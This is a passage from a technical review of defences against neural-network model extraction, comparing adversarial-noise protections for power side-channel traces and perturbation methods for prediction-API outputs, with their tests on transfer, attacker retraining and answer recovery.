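| Noise level | DeepSpeech (surrogate) | WaveNet (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 dB | 72.5% | 27.0% |
| −35.8 dB | 80.5% | 31.2% |
| −32.3 dB | 89.1% | 42.1% |
| −29.8 dB | 88.2% | 63.3% |

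WaveNet's success rate is 37% of DeepSpeech's at the lowest noise level and 72% at the highest. Stronger noise can therefore make up for part of the loss in transfer, though in a power trace it would use more of the defender's electricity. Some of the gain may be unrelated to transfer, because any loud noise disturbs a recogniser. Neekhara and colleagues showed that their pattern was far more effective on DeepSpeech than random noise of the same maximum amplitude, but they did not report this comparison for WaveNet.

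The noise also did not need precise timing. It always started at the beginning of a recording, even though the words came at different moments in each one. But AIAShield's noise has to match the timing of one protected model's layers.

Transfer is most likely to succeed when the unseen model is derived from the surrogate. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) made private copies of four public speech recognisers by training them further on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. Two of the recognisers are from the Whisper family, which are transformers that write the transcript one token at a time, and the other two use CTC. They calculated untargeted noise on each public model and played it to the private copies.

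The noise raised the copies' average word error rate, the counterpart of LER, from 16.4% to 92.6%. Across the 12 combinations of model and language, the error with noise ranged from 68.4% to 110.0%. On the public models, for which the noise was made, the average rose from 24.5% to 136%. The increase on the copies was therefore about two-thirds as large as on the public models.

Transfer to the speech models stayed strong even after they were trained further on up to 1,000 hours of speech. This could help a defender if attackers built their extractors from a public extractor that the defender can also download. The result is weak evidence about extractors that attackers train from scratch, because the speech models started from the surrogate's weights.

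### From convolutional networks to transformers

AIAShield's decoy worked poorly on the Transformer extractor for CIFAR-10. More generally, noise from convolutional networks often transfers badly to transformers in image classification. Zhang and colleagues calculated untargeted noise on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and changed each pixel by at most 16 brightness steps. The table compares their method with the least effective of the six older methods on this surrogate.

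| Unseen model | Older method | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Six other convolutional networks (average) | 67.8% | 92.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 17.2% | 48.7% |
| PiT-S (transformer) | 19.2% | 49.9% |

Even with the better method, only about half of the noisy images fooled the transformers. MLP-Mixer and ResMLP, which have neither convolutional nor attention layers in their main blocks, were easier to fool, with fooling rates of 62.3% and 68.7%. The gap therefore varies among networks that lack convolutions.

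Wang and colleagues included a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, and their results make architecture look less important. They used PGD and OPS, a method that transforms the image while calculating the noise. The table gives the success rates of untargeted noise, again limited to 16 brightness steps.

| Surrogate and method | On ConvNeXt-B | On ViT-B (transformer) | On Swin-B (transformer) |
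|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, OPS | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, OPS | – | 92.8% | 96.6% |

PGD noise from ResNet-50 hardly transferred to ConvNeXt-B, although both networks are convolutional. OPS noise from ConvNeXt-B fooled both transformers more than 90% of the time. The choice of surrogate and method can thus affect transfer more than the difference between convolutional networks and transformers does.

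These high rates depend on strong noise. When Wang and colleagues reduced the limit to 4 brightness steps, OPS noise from ResNet-50 fooled ConvNeXt-B 21.8% of the time, Swin-B 13.0% and ViT-B 8.2%. Targeted noise usually failed even at 16 steps. OPS produced the intended label on 20.2% of images with ConvNeXt-B, 10.6% with ViT-B and 4.4% with Swin-B, and no other method they tried exceeded 3.2% on any of the three models.

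A difference in training can hinder transfer more than a difference in architecture. With a limit of 4 steps, Wang and colleagues' PGD noise from an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded only 0.4% of the time against a ResNet-50 trained to resist noise, compared with 32.2% for noise calculated on the resistant network. Among networks trained to resist noise, PGD noise from ResNet-50 was more effective on the transformer ViT-B (8.4%) than on the convolutional ConvNeXt-B (1.4%).

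### How far the image results apply to power traces

The percentages for images do not apply to power traces, because Mercury's two extractors have more in common than ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Both receive the same averaged trace and begin with convolution. The Transformer extractor is also small, whereas vision transformers such as ViT-B divide the image into square patches and process them in many layers. This suggests that the extractors differ less than the image models do, which would fit the finding that AIAShield's untargeted noise affected the Transformer more than random noise did.

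The gap could also be larger because an image classifier outputs one label, whereas Mercury's Transformer outputs a sequence in which every label depends on the earlier ones. One wrong label near the beginning can therefore change the rest, which helps untargeted noise but may prevent targeted noise from producing the intended sequence. Noise designed for the CNN-RNN-CTC extractor doesn't account for this dependence.

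The method may also partly explain the poor decoy result. AIAShield calculates its targeted noise with a version of PGD, and in Wang and colleagues' untargeted tests from ResNet-50, plain PGD transferred worst, both to convolutional networks and to transformers. Yan and colleagues could separate the two causes by calculating the decoy noise on one Transformer extractor and testing it on another that was trained separately. If the noise failed there too, the difference in architecture could not be the main reason.

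## Does the protection survive an attacker who trains on protected traces?

An extractor with an unfamiliar design was still trained on clean traces, like the surrogate, so it probably relies on much of the same leakage. This is a reason to expect the noise to transfer. That reason is weaker when the attacker trains on protected traces, because the extractor then learns to rely on leakage that the noise leaves intact, and to recognise the noise itself if that helps. In the gradient formula, retraining changes the attacker's gradient *g*ₐ, while the noise still points along the gradient of a surrogate trained only on clean traces.

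To train this way, the attacker needs protected traces of networks whose layers are known. Recordings of the protected model alone are not enough, because the attacker doesn't know its layers. But the method behind AdvProtego is public, so an attacker could calculate noise for other networks, run a noise generator beside them and record the result. This would only approximate the defence, because the noise would come from a different surrogate. If a company sold the defence as a product, attackers could buy it and record the real noise.

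### Cleaning the trace

Yan and colleagues tested AdvProtego against attackers who know about the defence, but none trains an extractor on protected traces. Three of their methods come from image classification. Random resizing and padding shifts the trace so that the noise no longer lines up with the layers. Bit-depth reduction rounds every value to 8 bits to erase small changes. Randomised smoothing trains the extractor on traces with added Gaussian noise. This comes closest to training on protected traces, but the extractor learns to tolerate random noise, not the defender's.

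They tried all three on power traces of MNIST networks protected with targeted noise. If an attack recovered the decoy exactly, the extracted model's accuracy would fall by 2.9 points.

| Attacker's method | LER to true architecture | LER to decoy | Drop in extracted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 15.3% | 2.2 points |
| Resizing and padding | 73.5% | 46.3% | 1.2 points |
| Bit-depth reduction | 76.1% | 46.5% | 1.3 points |
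| Randomised smoothing | 68.7% | 5.9% | 2.5 points |

Resizing and bit-depth reduction nearly halve the attacker's loss of accuracy, but they do not reveal the protected model. They move the extracted sequences away from the decoy, but also slightly further from the true architecture. This helps an attacker who wants a decent network, but not one who wants this particular design. Randomised smoothing backfires by bringing the extracted sequences even closer to the decoy.

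The apparent success of the first two methods may also be chance. Moving the noise generator alone had changed the LER to the decoy by a similar amount, from 44.3% to 15.3%. Rounding to 8 bits is also unlikely to have a large effect, because 256 levels preserve any noise larger than about 0.4% of the trace's range.

On the GPU, Yan and colleagues tried to filter out untargeted noise. Without a filter, the LER was 1.57. A low-pass filter, which removes fast fluctuations, lowered it to 1.23, median smoothing to 0.96, and a combination of Gaussian and low-pass filtering to 0.89. They call these improvements "marginal".

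The word describes the attacker's gain better than it describes the size of the change. The best filter removes 43% of the errors, which for a network of 100 layers means 89 edits instead of 157. That is an LER of 0.89, however, and an extractor that returns nothing has an LER of 1.00. Much of the improvement may come from the filter removing layers that never existed, without uncovering many real ones. Even after filtering, the LER is higher than the 0.56 to 0.58 that two rival kinds of noise caused with no filter.

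This test may understate how well filtering works, though. Filtered traces differ from the traces an extractor normally trains on, and that alone can cause errors. An attacker would filter the training traces too, but the AdvProtego paper does not mention retraining the extractor on filtered traces. It also does not report the error on filtered clean traces, which would show how much of the 0.89 is due to the filter.

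Yan and colleagues say the filters failed because the noise uses the same hardware as normal activity, which makes the two statistically similar. This is a good reason for a fixed formula to fail, but a neural network can learn subtler differences. *Adversarial Examples as a defense against Side-Channel Attacks* (Korpas Kamarianos, 2021) describes how Wu and Picek cleaned traces with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn noisy traces into clean ones. This made attacks feasible again on ciphers protected by several common kinds of disturbance. An attacker who recorded networks with and without AdvProtego's noise would have the pairs of traces needed to train such an autoencoder.

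### When the noise becomes a clue

Research on ciphers offers more direct evidence about retraining. Picek, Jap and Bhasin (2019), in *When adversary becomes the guardian*, proposed calculated noise as a defence against classifiers that recover encryption keys from side-channel traces, and reported that the same noise could mislead a range of these classifiers. Korpas Kamarianos points out that they trained the classifiers on clean traces and added the noise only to the test traces. An attacker on a cipher usually trains on an identical device, which would be running the same defence.

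Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, tested an attacker who does train on the noise. They recorded 60,000 power traces of a small processor running AES, then changed a single point in each trace so that a trained network would misread it. A new convolutional network trained on 50,000 of the altered traces needed about 20 further traces to recover the targeted key byte, compared with about 100 for an attack on unprotected traces.

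The factor of five is uncertain, because elsewhere in the same paper attacks on the unprotected cipher needed between 10 and 340 traces, depending on the network and the labels. But the noise clearly gave no protection and probably helped the attacker.

The reason is that the noise depended on the secret. Each trace had the label 0 or 1, and Gu and colleagues altered it until the original network chose the wrong label, usually with a confidence above 0.95. Traces labelled 0 therefore received noise that the original network associated with 1, and vice versa. The new network trained with the correct labels, so it could learn the opposite associations. Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment used the same effect to train a network to classify images from the noise alone.

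Gu and colleagues then built a defence whose noise does not depend on the key. They calculated noise that pushed every trace towards the same label, and found that most of it fell near three points in the first round of encryption. At each point, the processor inserts up to two extra instructions, chosen at random before every encryption.

Attackers again trained on 50,000 protected traces. Their convolutional network identified the label 50.6% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did not recover the key byte within 10,000 traces. With the extra instructions in random places instead, the same type of network reached 63.0% and recovered the key byte from 2,650 traces. Calculated placement therefore protected better than random placement, even against an attacker who had retrained.

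This protection tripled the running time, mainly because the processor recompiles the program before every encryption. The extra instructions also shift the rest of the trace by a varying amount, which makes the trace harder to read. AdvProtego's noise runs beside the protected model without delaying it, so it does not shift the trace in this way.

### Is fixed noise an advantage or a weakness?

AdvProtego's universal noise is the same in every run of a given protected model but differs between architectures. Neither the AIAShield nor the AdvProtego paper tests how this affects an attacker who retrains on protected traces, so the arguments on both sides are untested.

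Fixed noise has the advantage that averaging does not remove it. If an attacker averages 100 runs, random noise shrinks to a tenth of its amplitude, while a fixed pattern keeps its full strength. Yan and colleagues criticise random noise because repeated measurements can filter it out. This matters in practice because someone who provides a model to customers runs it many thousands of times.

The weakness is that an extractor can learn a fixed pattern. Let *T*(*M*) be the average trace of architecture *M*, and δ(*M*) the noise calculated for it. The attacker sees

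*T*(*M*) + δ(*M*)

and both terms depend on *M*. An extractor that has trained only on *T*(*M*) may give the wrong answer, but one that has trained on the sum can learn which sum belongs to which architecture. The noise hides the architecture from every possible extractor only if different architectures produce the same protected traces, and neither of AdvProtego's objectives requires that. As with the altered AES traces, the noise might even make two architectures easier to tell apart.

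The attacker does not know δ(*M*) and would have to approximate it using another surrogate. This may be easiest when the defence otherwise works best, because noise transfers well between models with similar gradients, and surrogates with similar gradients would also produce similar noise. A defender whose noise transfers to most extractors should therefore expect that attackers can calculate something close to it.

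An attacker could most easily recognise an architecture by its noise after training on that same architecture. For an unfamiliar network, the extractor would have to learn how the noise depends on individual layers, which is much harder. Mercury's tests included no unfamiliar networks, so they cannot show whether an extractor could do this.

Mercury's test with a relocated sensor offers an analogy for how little extra data an extractor might need to adapt. Yan and colleagues added only 10% more training traces from each new position. At the centre of the chip, the added traces lowered the CNN-RNN-CTC extractor's error from 0.51 to 0.15 and the Transformer's from 0.59 to 0.11. At the bottom right, however, the CNN-RNN-CTC error fell only from 0.25 to 0.23.

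AdvProtego's noise is calculated to target the leakage that an extractor uses, whereas moving a sensor changes the trace without being designed to cause errors. Retraining might therefore help an extractor less against the noise than it did against a new sensor position. But the fixed disguise for input images in Etim and colleagues' tests was also deliberate, and retraining largely defeated it.

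### Who adapts last?

A defender can respond to retraining by calculating new noise. In *DeepCloak*, İnci, Eisenbarth and Sunar (2018) tested both retraining and new noise with classifiers that recognise which of 20 encryption programs a computer is running. The classifiers read the processor's performance counters, which count events such as executed instructions and cache misses, and the best was over 99% accurate.

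Calculated noise made the classifier fail. The attacker then trained a new classifier on noisy traces and also used defensive distillation, in which a second network learns from the probabilities the first one assigns. The new classifier identified some of the noisy traces correctly, but when the defender calculated fresh noise on it, that classifier failed too.

İnci and colleagues conclude that their defence withstands an attacker who adapts. In their experiment, however, the defender adapts last and can use the attacker's new classifier to calculate the noise. A model owner has neither advantage, because the attacker can record the noise first and then train in private. The owner can still train the noise in advance against a simulated attacker who keeps learning.

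### Noise trained against a learning attacker

*Defensive ML* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2023) took this approach, and *FriendlyFoe* (Nam, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. Both systems protect cryptographic keys and the identity of the running program, but not the architecture of a machine-learning model.

FriendlyFoe doesn't store a noise pattern. A small neural network, the Defender, generates the noise while the protected program runs:

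1. It reads the most recent 16 or 32 measurements of the signal.
2. From these, it calculates a mean for the next part of the signal.
3. A random generator draws target values around this mean.
4. The system adds the difference between each target value and the actual measurement.

The noise therefore responds to what the program is doing, and it also differs from run to run.

The Defender trains together with two opponents. A *classifier* tries to identify the secret from the noisy signal. A *discriminator* measures how far apart the noisy signals of different secrets lie. The 2023 version gives the Defender's loss as

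KL(*f*(*x* + *p*), *u*) − λ₁*L*_D + λ₂ max(0, ‖*p*‖ − *P*)

The first term is smallest when the classifier *f*, given the signal *x* plus noise *p*, assigns every secret equal probability (*u*). The second lowers the Defender's loss when the discriminator's loss *L*_D is high, meaning the discriminator can't separate the secrets. The third penalises noise whose size exceeds a limit *P*, and the λs weight the last two terms.

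This aim differs from AdvProtego's. Nam and colleagues argue that defending a side channel takes more than fooling one classifier, since the attacker can always switch to a better one. An extractor that is reliably wrong can also give the secret away. If it always reads a key bit of 1 as 0 and a key bit of 0 as 1, the attacker only has to reverse its answers. The classifier keeps retraining alongside the Defender, so noise that only swaps the answers soon stops working.

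After this training, Nam and colleagues freeze the Defender and play the attacker, training seven new classifiers on protected signals from a separate data set. They then test the classifiers on further protected signals. Defensive ML and FriendlyFoe both judge the defence by the most accurate classifier.

In the first test, the attacker tries to read the key bits of two cryptographic algorithms, RSA and EdDSA. The program running the algorithm accesses memory in a pattern that depends on the key. These accesses slow down the attacker's own, which the attacker times from another processor core. The Defender delays memory responses to disguise the pattern. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

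| Attacker's classifier | RSA | EdDSA |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 16 layers (as used to train the Defender) | 0.533 | 0.603 |
| Convolutional, 25 layers | 0.530 | 0.601 |
| Convolutional, twice as wide | 0.537 | 0.598 |
| Recurrent | 0.505 | 0.549 |
| Attention-based | 0.508 | 0.560 |
| Support vector machine | 0.519 | 0.501 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.506 | 0.499 |

The recurrent and attention-based classifiers did worse than the convolutional ones, although the Defender had trained only against a convolutional classifier and the discriminator. Here the noise transferred to unfamiliar designs even after they had trained on it. AdvProtego's tests don't cover this combination.

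The protection is not complete. With 1,200 test signals for each algorithm, guessing would typically land within about 1.4 percentage points of 50%, and an accuracy of 60.3% is far outside that range. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over about 100 observations of the same EdDSA bit would be right about 98% of the time.

The attackers also had little training data. Each classifier trained on 3,600 protected signals, whereas Mercury's extractors had about 432,000 traces. More data might have raised the accuracy. For this test, Nam and colleagues added the delays to recorded signals instead of building the Defender into a memory controller.

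The second test ran on a real computer. The attacker used power readings to identify which of ten programs was running, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. A convolutional classifier reached 91.7% without a defence, 23.5% when an earlier system named Maya disguised the signal with random shapes, and 16.9% with FriendlyFoe. The attacker had again trained on protected signals. The protection made programs take 58% longer on average and use 69% more energy, whereas AdvProtego caused no measurable slowdown.

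Nam and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need to observe about 111 runs to identify a program protected this way, compared with 30 under Maya. They note that attackers often cannot make a program run again. A model that serves customers runs with every request, so a small leak per run would be more serious for such a model.

Yan and colleagues dismiss this earlier research, including FriendlyFoe, as tested only in simulation or idealised conditions. That is wrong for FriendlyFoe's power test and for Gu and colleagues' defence, which ran on a real processor. Yan and colleagues also object, correctly, that recovering a whole sequence of layers is a different task from reading one key bit or choosing among ten programs.

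It is also unclear whether one Defender could protect many architectures. In the 2023 version, a Defender trained on EdDSA protected RSA poorly, and the attacker's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.1%. In the redesigned 2024 version, it rose only from 53.7% to 54.2%. For neural networks, sharing a Defender would also help because the noise would no longer be calculated for one particular architecture.

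### The missing experiment on extractors

A comparable test of AdvProtego would start with the random networks that Yan and colleagues already use:

1. Calculate noise for each network and record its protected traces.
2. Train new CNN-RNN-CTC and Transformer extractors on these traces, with the true layer sequences as labels.
3. Test them on new protected recordings of the same networks, and on protected networks that were not in the training data.
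4. Repeat the test with the attacker's training noise calculated on a different surrogate from the defender's.
5. Report the LER of the most accurate extractor.

The held-out networks in step 3 would show whether the extractor has learned to identify layers despite the noise or only to recognise patterns it saw in training. Step 4 would show how much the defender gains by keeping the surrogate secret.

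As a simpler check that needs no new recordings, the defender could train an extractor on the calculated noise patterns alone and see whether it can predict the layers of held-out networks. If it does better than an extractor trained with shuffled labels, the noise itself reveals part of the architecture.

The defender could then calculate several patterns for each network and switch between them at random, so that the noise varies from run to run, as it does in FriendlyFoe. Testing this defence and a single fixed pattern against extractors retrained on each would show whether variation makes the noise harder to learn. The attacker should also be allowed to average many runs, because switching is less resistant to averaging than a fixed pattern.

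## Does transfer hold for noise in the answers of a prediction API?

An attacker who copies a model through its prediction API has to train on the answers that the owner alters, whereas a side-channel attacker can choose whether to train on protected traces. The defence therefore transfers only if the altered answers have a similar effect on the weights of the surrogate and the clone.

The owner has little room for noise, because a ten-class image classifier returns only ten probabilities, which must add up to 1. The usual measure of the change is the sum of the absolute differences between the clean and altered probabilities, and this sum can't exceed 2. Moving a quarter of the total probability to other classes gives a sum of 0.5.

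### From altered answers to altered weights

Let *y*ₖ be the probability that the protected model gives to class *k*, and *F*ₖ the probability that the clone gives to it. The clone normally minimises the cross-entropy loss

ℓ = −Σ *y*ₖ log *F*ₖ

and each training step moves its weights in the direction

*u* = −∇ℓ = Σ *y*ₖ*g*ₖ

where *g*ₖ is the gradient of log *F*ₖ with respect to the clone's weights. Moving the weights along *g*ₖ makes the clone more confident of class *k*. A training step is therefore an average of these class directions, weighted by the returned probabilities. If the owner returns altered probabilities *ỹ*ₖ, the step becomes *a* = Σ *ỹ*ₖ*g*ₖ.

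This holds for a clone of any architecture, but the owner doesn't know the class directions, which depend on the clone's design and change as it learns. The surrogate and the clone may have different numbers of weights, in which case nobody can compare their gradients entry by entry. The altered answers can still affect both networks similarly if the class directions relate to one another in the same way in each, for example if the directions for "cat" and "dog" are nearly opposite in both.

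### Prediction poisoning

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, choose the altered answer that turns the training step as far as possible from its clean direction. If θ is the angle between *a* and *u*, they

maximise 2(1 − cos θ), where cos θ = *a*·*u* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*u*‖)

The altered probabilities must add up to 1 and stay within a set distance ε of the clean ones. A stricter version also keeps the most likely class the same.

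The product *a*·*u* equals Σⱼ Σₖ *ỹ*ⱼ*y*ₖ(*g*ⱼ·*g*ₖ), and the two lengths expand in the same way, so the angle depends on the clone only through the products *g*ⱼ·*g*ₖ. For ten classes, the surrogate has to match a ten-by-ten table of these products, up to a common factor, instead of millions of gradient entries.

As an example, take a surrogate with only two weights and three classes, and a distance limit of 0.4.

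| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class direction *g*ₖ | (2, −2) | (−1, 3) | (−1, −1) |
| Clean answer | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Prediction poisoning | 0.525 | 0.4 | 0.075 |
| Gradient redirection | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The clean step is 0.7·(2, −2) + 0.2·(−1, 3) + 0.1·(−1, −1) = (1.1, −0.9). Orekondy and colleagues' method first tries the three answers that put all the probability on one class. These turn the step by 6° for cat, 148° for dog and 96° for fox, so the method picks dog, which turns it furthest. It then mixes "certainly a dog" into the clean answer up to the distance limit, which here allows a weight of one quarter on the dog answer. The mixed answer still shows the customer cat as the most likely class, but the step becomes (0.575, 0.075), 47° from the clean one.

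A training step that the noise turns by less than 90° still moves the clone toward the clean answer, though less directly. Orekondy and colleagues measured this angle on clones whose weights they had not used to calculate the noise. At a distance limit of 1, the average angle was between 35° and 38° on three datasets. With no effective limit, it was between 77° and 91°, compared with 115° in a separate test where they used the clone's own weights. So the deviation transfers, but at limits customers might tolerate, most of each training step still moves the clone toward the clean answer.

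The defence still had a large effect on the clone's accuracy. When the attacker sent 50,000 unrelated images to a digit classifier trained on MNIST, the defence reduced the clone's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the protected model lost less than one point. On CUB200, which has 200 bird species, the clone's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9% and the protected model lost two points.

### Gradient redirection

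Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, choose a target direction *z* in the space of weights and push every training step along it:

maximise *z*·*a* = Σ *ỹ*ₖ*s*ₖ, where *s*ₖ = *z*·*g*ₖ

Each class now has a single score *s*ₖ, and the objective is linear in the answer. Mazeika and colleagues proved that the best answer within the limit adds ε/2 of probability to the class with the highest score and takes it from the classes with the lowest scores, emptying the lowest first.

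In the example, let *z* = (1, 1). The scores are 0 for cat, 2 for dog and −2 for fox. With a limit of 0.4, the owner adds 0.2 to dog by taking all of fox's 0.1 and another 0.1 from cat. The step becomes (0.8, 0), so the push along *z* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. The answer from prediction poisoning would give a push of 0.65, although it turns the step further from its clean direction (47° instead of 39°).

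Prediction poisoning needs a separate gradient for every class. Gradient redirection computes all the scores at once by differentiating through the surrogate's gradient calculation, which takes about three extra runs of the surrogate. Mazeika and colleagues measured 0.42 seconds per CUB200 query for gradient redirection and 2.66 seconds for prediction poisoning.

The complete defence, GRAD², uses a target direction with a 1 for every weight. This target is the same for every query, so the pushes add up. If the owner instead turned each training step away from its own clean direction, the errors on different images could cancel out. The common target worked better in the paper's tests. It also has the same meaning in any network, a slight increase in every weight. A random direction among the surrogate's weights would have no counterpart in a clone whose neurons had learned different things.

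Only the order of the scores affects the solution, so the surrogate and the clone only need to rank the classes in the same order. If their rankings differ, the noise can backfire. For example, with scores of −2 for dog and 2 for fox, the same altered answer would change the push along *z* from −0.2 to −0.8.

### Tests on unseen clones

Mazeika and colleagues measured the alignment directly, which nobody has reported doing for extractors. They calculated how much closer altered answers brought the clone's training step to the target direction than clean answers did. Surrogates trained on the attacker's queries transferred best, and those with random starting weights transferred very poorly. Better transfer also led to less accurate clones.

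Orekondy and colleagues had found that trained surrogates worked worse than untrained ones, so they used an untrained one. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that trained surrogates had looked worse because earlier researchers trained them on the owner's data instead of the attacker's queries. But the method of Mazeika and colleagues needs all the queries before the API answers any, so they assume that the attacker sends them in one batch. A real API has to answer each query as it arrives, and it can't easily tell an attacker's queries from a customer's.

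Both teams also tried clones with other architectures. Orekondy and colleagues calculated the noise on a VGG16 and tested it on ResNet-34, DenseNet and AlexNet clones, using CIFAR-10. Mazeika and colleagues calculated theirs on a 40-layer Wide ResNet and tested it on a VGG16. Both report that the defence stayed effective, but they show the results only as curves, without exact values. All of these networks are convolutional, so the tests don't show whether the noise transfers to a transformer.

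Wrong answers harm any clone to some extent, so both defences need to be compared with random noise, which here shifts each answer towards a randomly chosen wrong class. Mazeika and colleagues made this comparison in 2022, and Wu, Fu and colleagues repeated it in 2024 in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the clone lost with calculated noise than with random noise. Every defence lowered the protected model's accuracy by one percentage point. "Similar" queries show the same kinds of object as the protected model's training images.

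| Protected model, queries | Poisoning, 2022 | Poisoning, 2024 | GRAD², 2022 | GRAD², 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, unrelated | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10, similar | 2.8 | 0.3 | 6.6 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-100, unrelated | 1.3 | 6.7 | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-100, similar | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| CUB200, unrelated | 1.6 | −3.7 | 4.1 | −2.2 |
| CUB200, similar | 1.1 | −4.4 | 5.6 | −3.7 |

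Calculated noise always did more harm than random noise in the 2022 tests, but random noise did more harm on CUB200 in the 2024 tests. With unrelated queries, the clone's accuracy there was 48.9% without a defence, 33.5% with random noise and 35.7% with the calculated noise of GRAD². Most of the damage came simply from the answers being wrong, which doesn't require a surrogate. Differences in architecture don't explain the disagreement, because both teams used ResNet-50 for CUB200.

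The results depend on how much noise customers will accept. In Mazeika and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with similar queries, the clone had an error of 9.0% without a defence. GRAD² raised it to only 9.5% at a distance of 0.1, and to 15.5% at 0.5.

Mazeika and colleagues also used targeted gradient redirection, choosing *z* to make a clone assign a secret image to a chosen class, which could later help to prove theft. They write that this is possible without access to the clone, but their reported experiment used the clone's own weights. It is therefore uncertain whether targeted noise works on an unseen clone, and the same uncertainty applies to decoy architectures. *Honeypotnet Backdoor Attacks Against Model Extraction* (2025) has the related aim of planting a backdoor in the attacker's clone.

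### A fixed matrix instead of a gradient for every query

Wu and colleagues use the surrogate only in advance. Their defence multiplies every answer by a fixed table *T*, the *noise transition matrix*. Row *j* specifies how the API spreads the probability of class *j* over all the classes. For example, if there are three classes and each keeps 60% of its probability and passes 20% to each of the other two, the answer (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.48, 0.28, 0.24).

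The damage to the clone follows from the form of the loss. If the protected model is certain of class *j*, the API returns row *j*, and the clone's loss is

−Σ *T*ⱼₖ log *F*ₖ

The clone's loss on an altered answer equals its average loss over labels drawn at random with the probabilities in that answer. Training on the altered answers is therefore equivalent to training on partly mislabelled images. For less confident answers, Wu and colleagues prove a similar result in which some examples count more than others. The argument assumes that the clone trains on the full probabilities with cross-entropy, but assumes nothing about the clone's architecture.

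The surrogate helps to decide which classes the matrix should mix up. Wu and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. They try out one training step of the surrogate on the altered answers.
2. They adjust the matrix so that, after such a step, the surrogate gives less probability to the protected model's label. A second term in the objective keeps that label likely in the altered answer, for the customers' benefit.
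3. They let the surrogate take a real training step with the new matrix.

To see how much the optimisation adds, they compared the optimised matrix with a uniform one that has the same overall noise rate. The table gives the clone's accuracy with unrelated queries.

| Protected model | No defence | Uniform matrix | Optimised matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2% | 71.4% | 32.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.0% | 35.7% | 15.7% |
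| CUB200 | 48.9% | 30.2% | 18.3% |

The uniform matrix, which needs no surrogate, accounts for 26% of the total damage on CIFAR-10, 45% on CIFAR-100 and 61% on CUB200. The rest depends on the surrogate. The optimised matrix reduced the protected model's accuracy slightly more than the uniform one did. When each defence reduced accuracy by one point, the optimised matrix beat both GRAD² and prediction poisoning in all six combinations of dataset and queries.

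A matrix optimised for similar queries also kept much of its effect against an attacker with unrelated queries. This is transfer between training sets, not between architectures. In the main experiments, Wu and colleagues used ResNet-34 for the CIFAR models and ResNet-50 for CUB200.

A clone that reproduced the altered answers perfectly would nearly always predict the same class as the protected model, because the matrix is designed to keep that model's top class the most likely. The defence works only as long as the clone fails to learn the altered answers this well. Wu and colleagues found that the clone's loss of accuracy grew with the number of queries, although more queries might be expected to help it learn.

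### ModelGuard

Tang and colleagues developed two versions of ModelGuard, a defence that needs no surrogate. The versions make opposite assumptions about the attacker, but both keep the most likely class the same and limit how far the returned answer can be from the original.

ModelGuard-W assumes that the clone trains on the answers more or less unchanged. It moves probability from the protected model's high-probability classes to its low-probability ones. In the example with a limit of 0.4, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The calculation uses only the clean answer, so the defence does not depend on transfer between networks.

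ModelGuard-S assumes that the attacker knows the defence and tries to work out the clean answers first. It therefore gives the same altered answer to many different clean ones:

1. For each class, the API keeps an ordered list of earlier answers in which that class was the most likely.
2. When a new answer comes up, the API looks for the first entry on the list within the distance limit and returns that entry.
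3. If there is none, the API returns the new answer unchanged and adds it to the end of the list.

For example, after returning (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the API would give the same answer to a later query whose clean answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The attacker can't tell which of the two was the clean answer.

Tang and colleagues prove a limit on any attempt to recover the clean answers. If *h* is the uncertainty per probability that remains after the attacker has seen the altered answers (the conditional entropy), then

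average squared error ≥ e^(2*h*) / (2πe)

The limit applies to every possible recovery method, but it doesn't cap the clone's accuracy, because a clone can learn from the most likely class alone.

### Clones that learn from top labels

Some attackers discard the probabilities and train only on the top label, the most likely class. A defence that leaves the top label unchanged cannot weaken this attack, because the clone trains on the same data as it would without the defence.

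A clone trained on top labels alone loses less accuracy when there are few classes. Orekondy and colleagues found that, against an undefended model, the loss was only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but up to 23.4 points on CUB200. A defence that preserves labels can therefore achieve very little when there are few classes.

A defence can get below this floor by returning some wrong labels, but customers then receive wrong labels too. When Orekondy and colleagues allowed wrong labels on CIFAR-10, a clone trained on top labels still lost 9 points. GRAD² also changes some labels. Mazeika and colleagues found that clones trained on its top labels usually had a higher error than clones trained on its full answers, although strong noise harmed the top-label clones less.

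### Averaging and learned recovery

Averaging repeated answers for the same image doesn't remove noise that is the same every time, but an attacker can send slightly changed versions of the image and average the answers. Other attackers train a network to turn altered answers back into clean ones, as in *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023).

Tang and colleagues tested these methods on several defences. They also built a stronger recovery method, Partial Bayes, which estimates the clean answer by averaging many candidates that the defence would have altered in nearly the same way. The table gives the accuracy of clones of a CUB200 model. Prediction poisoning is the version that preserves the top label, and the last column shows a simple defence that returns only that label.

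| Clone trains on | No defence | Prediction poisoning | ModelGuard-W | ModelGuard-S | Top label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as returned | 71.3% | 49.9% | 32.1% | 53.0% | 49.1% |
| Top labels | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Averages over altered images | 66.1% | 48.8% | 29.8% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
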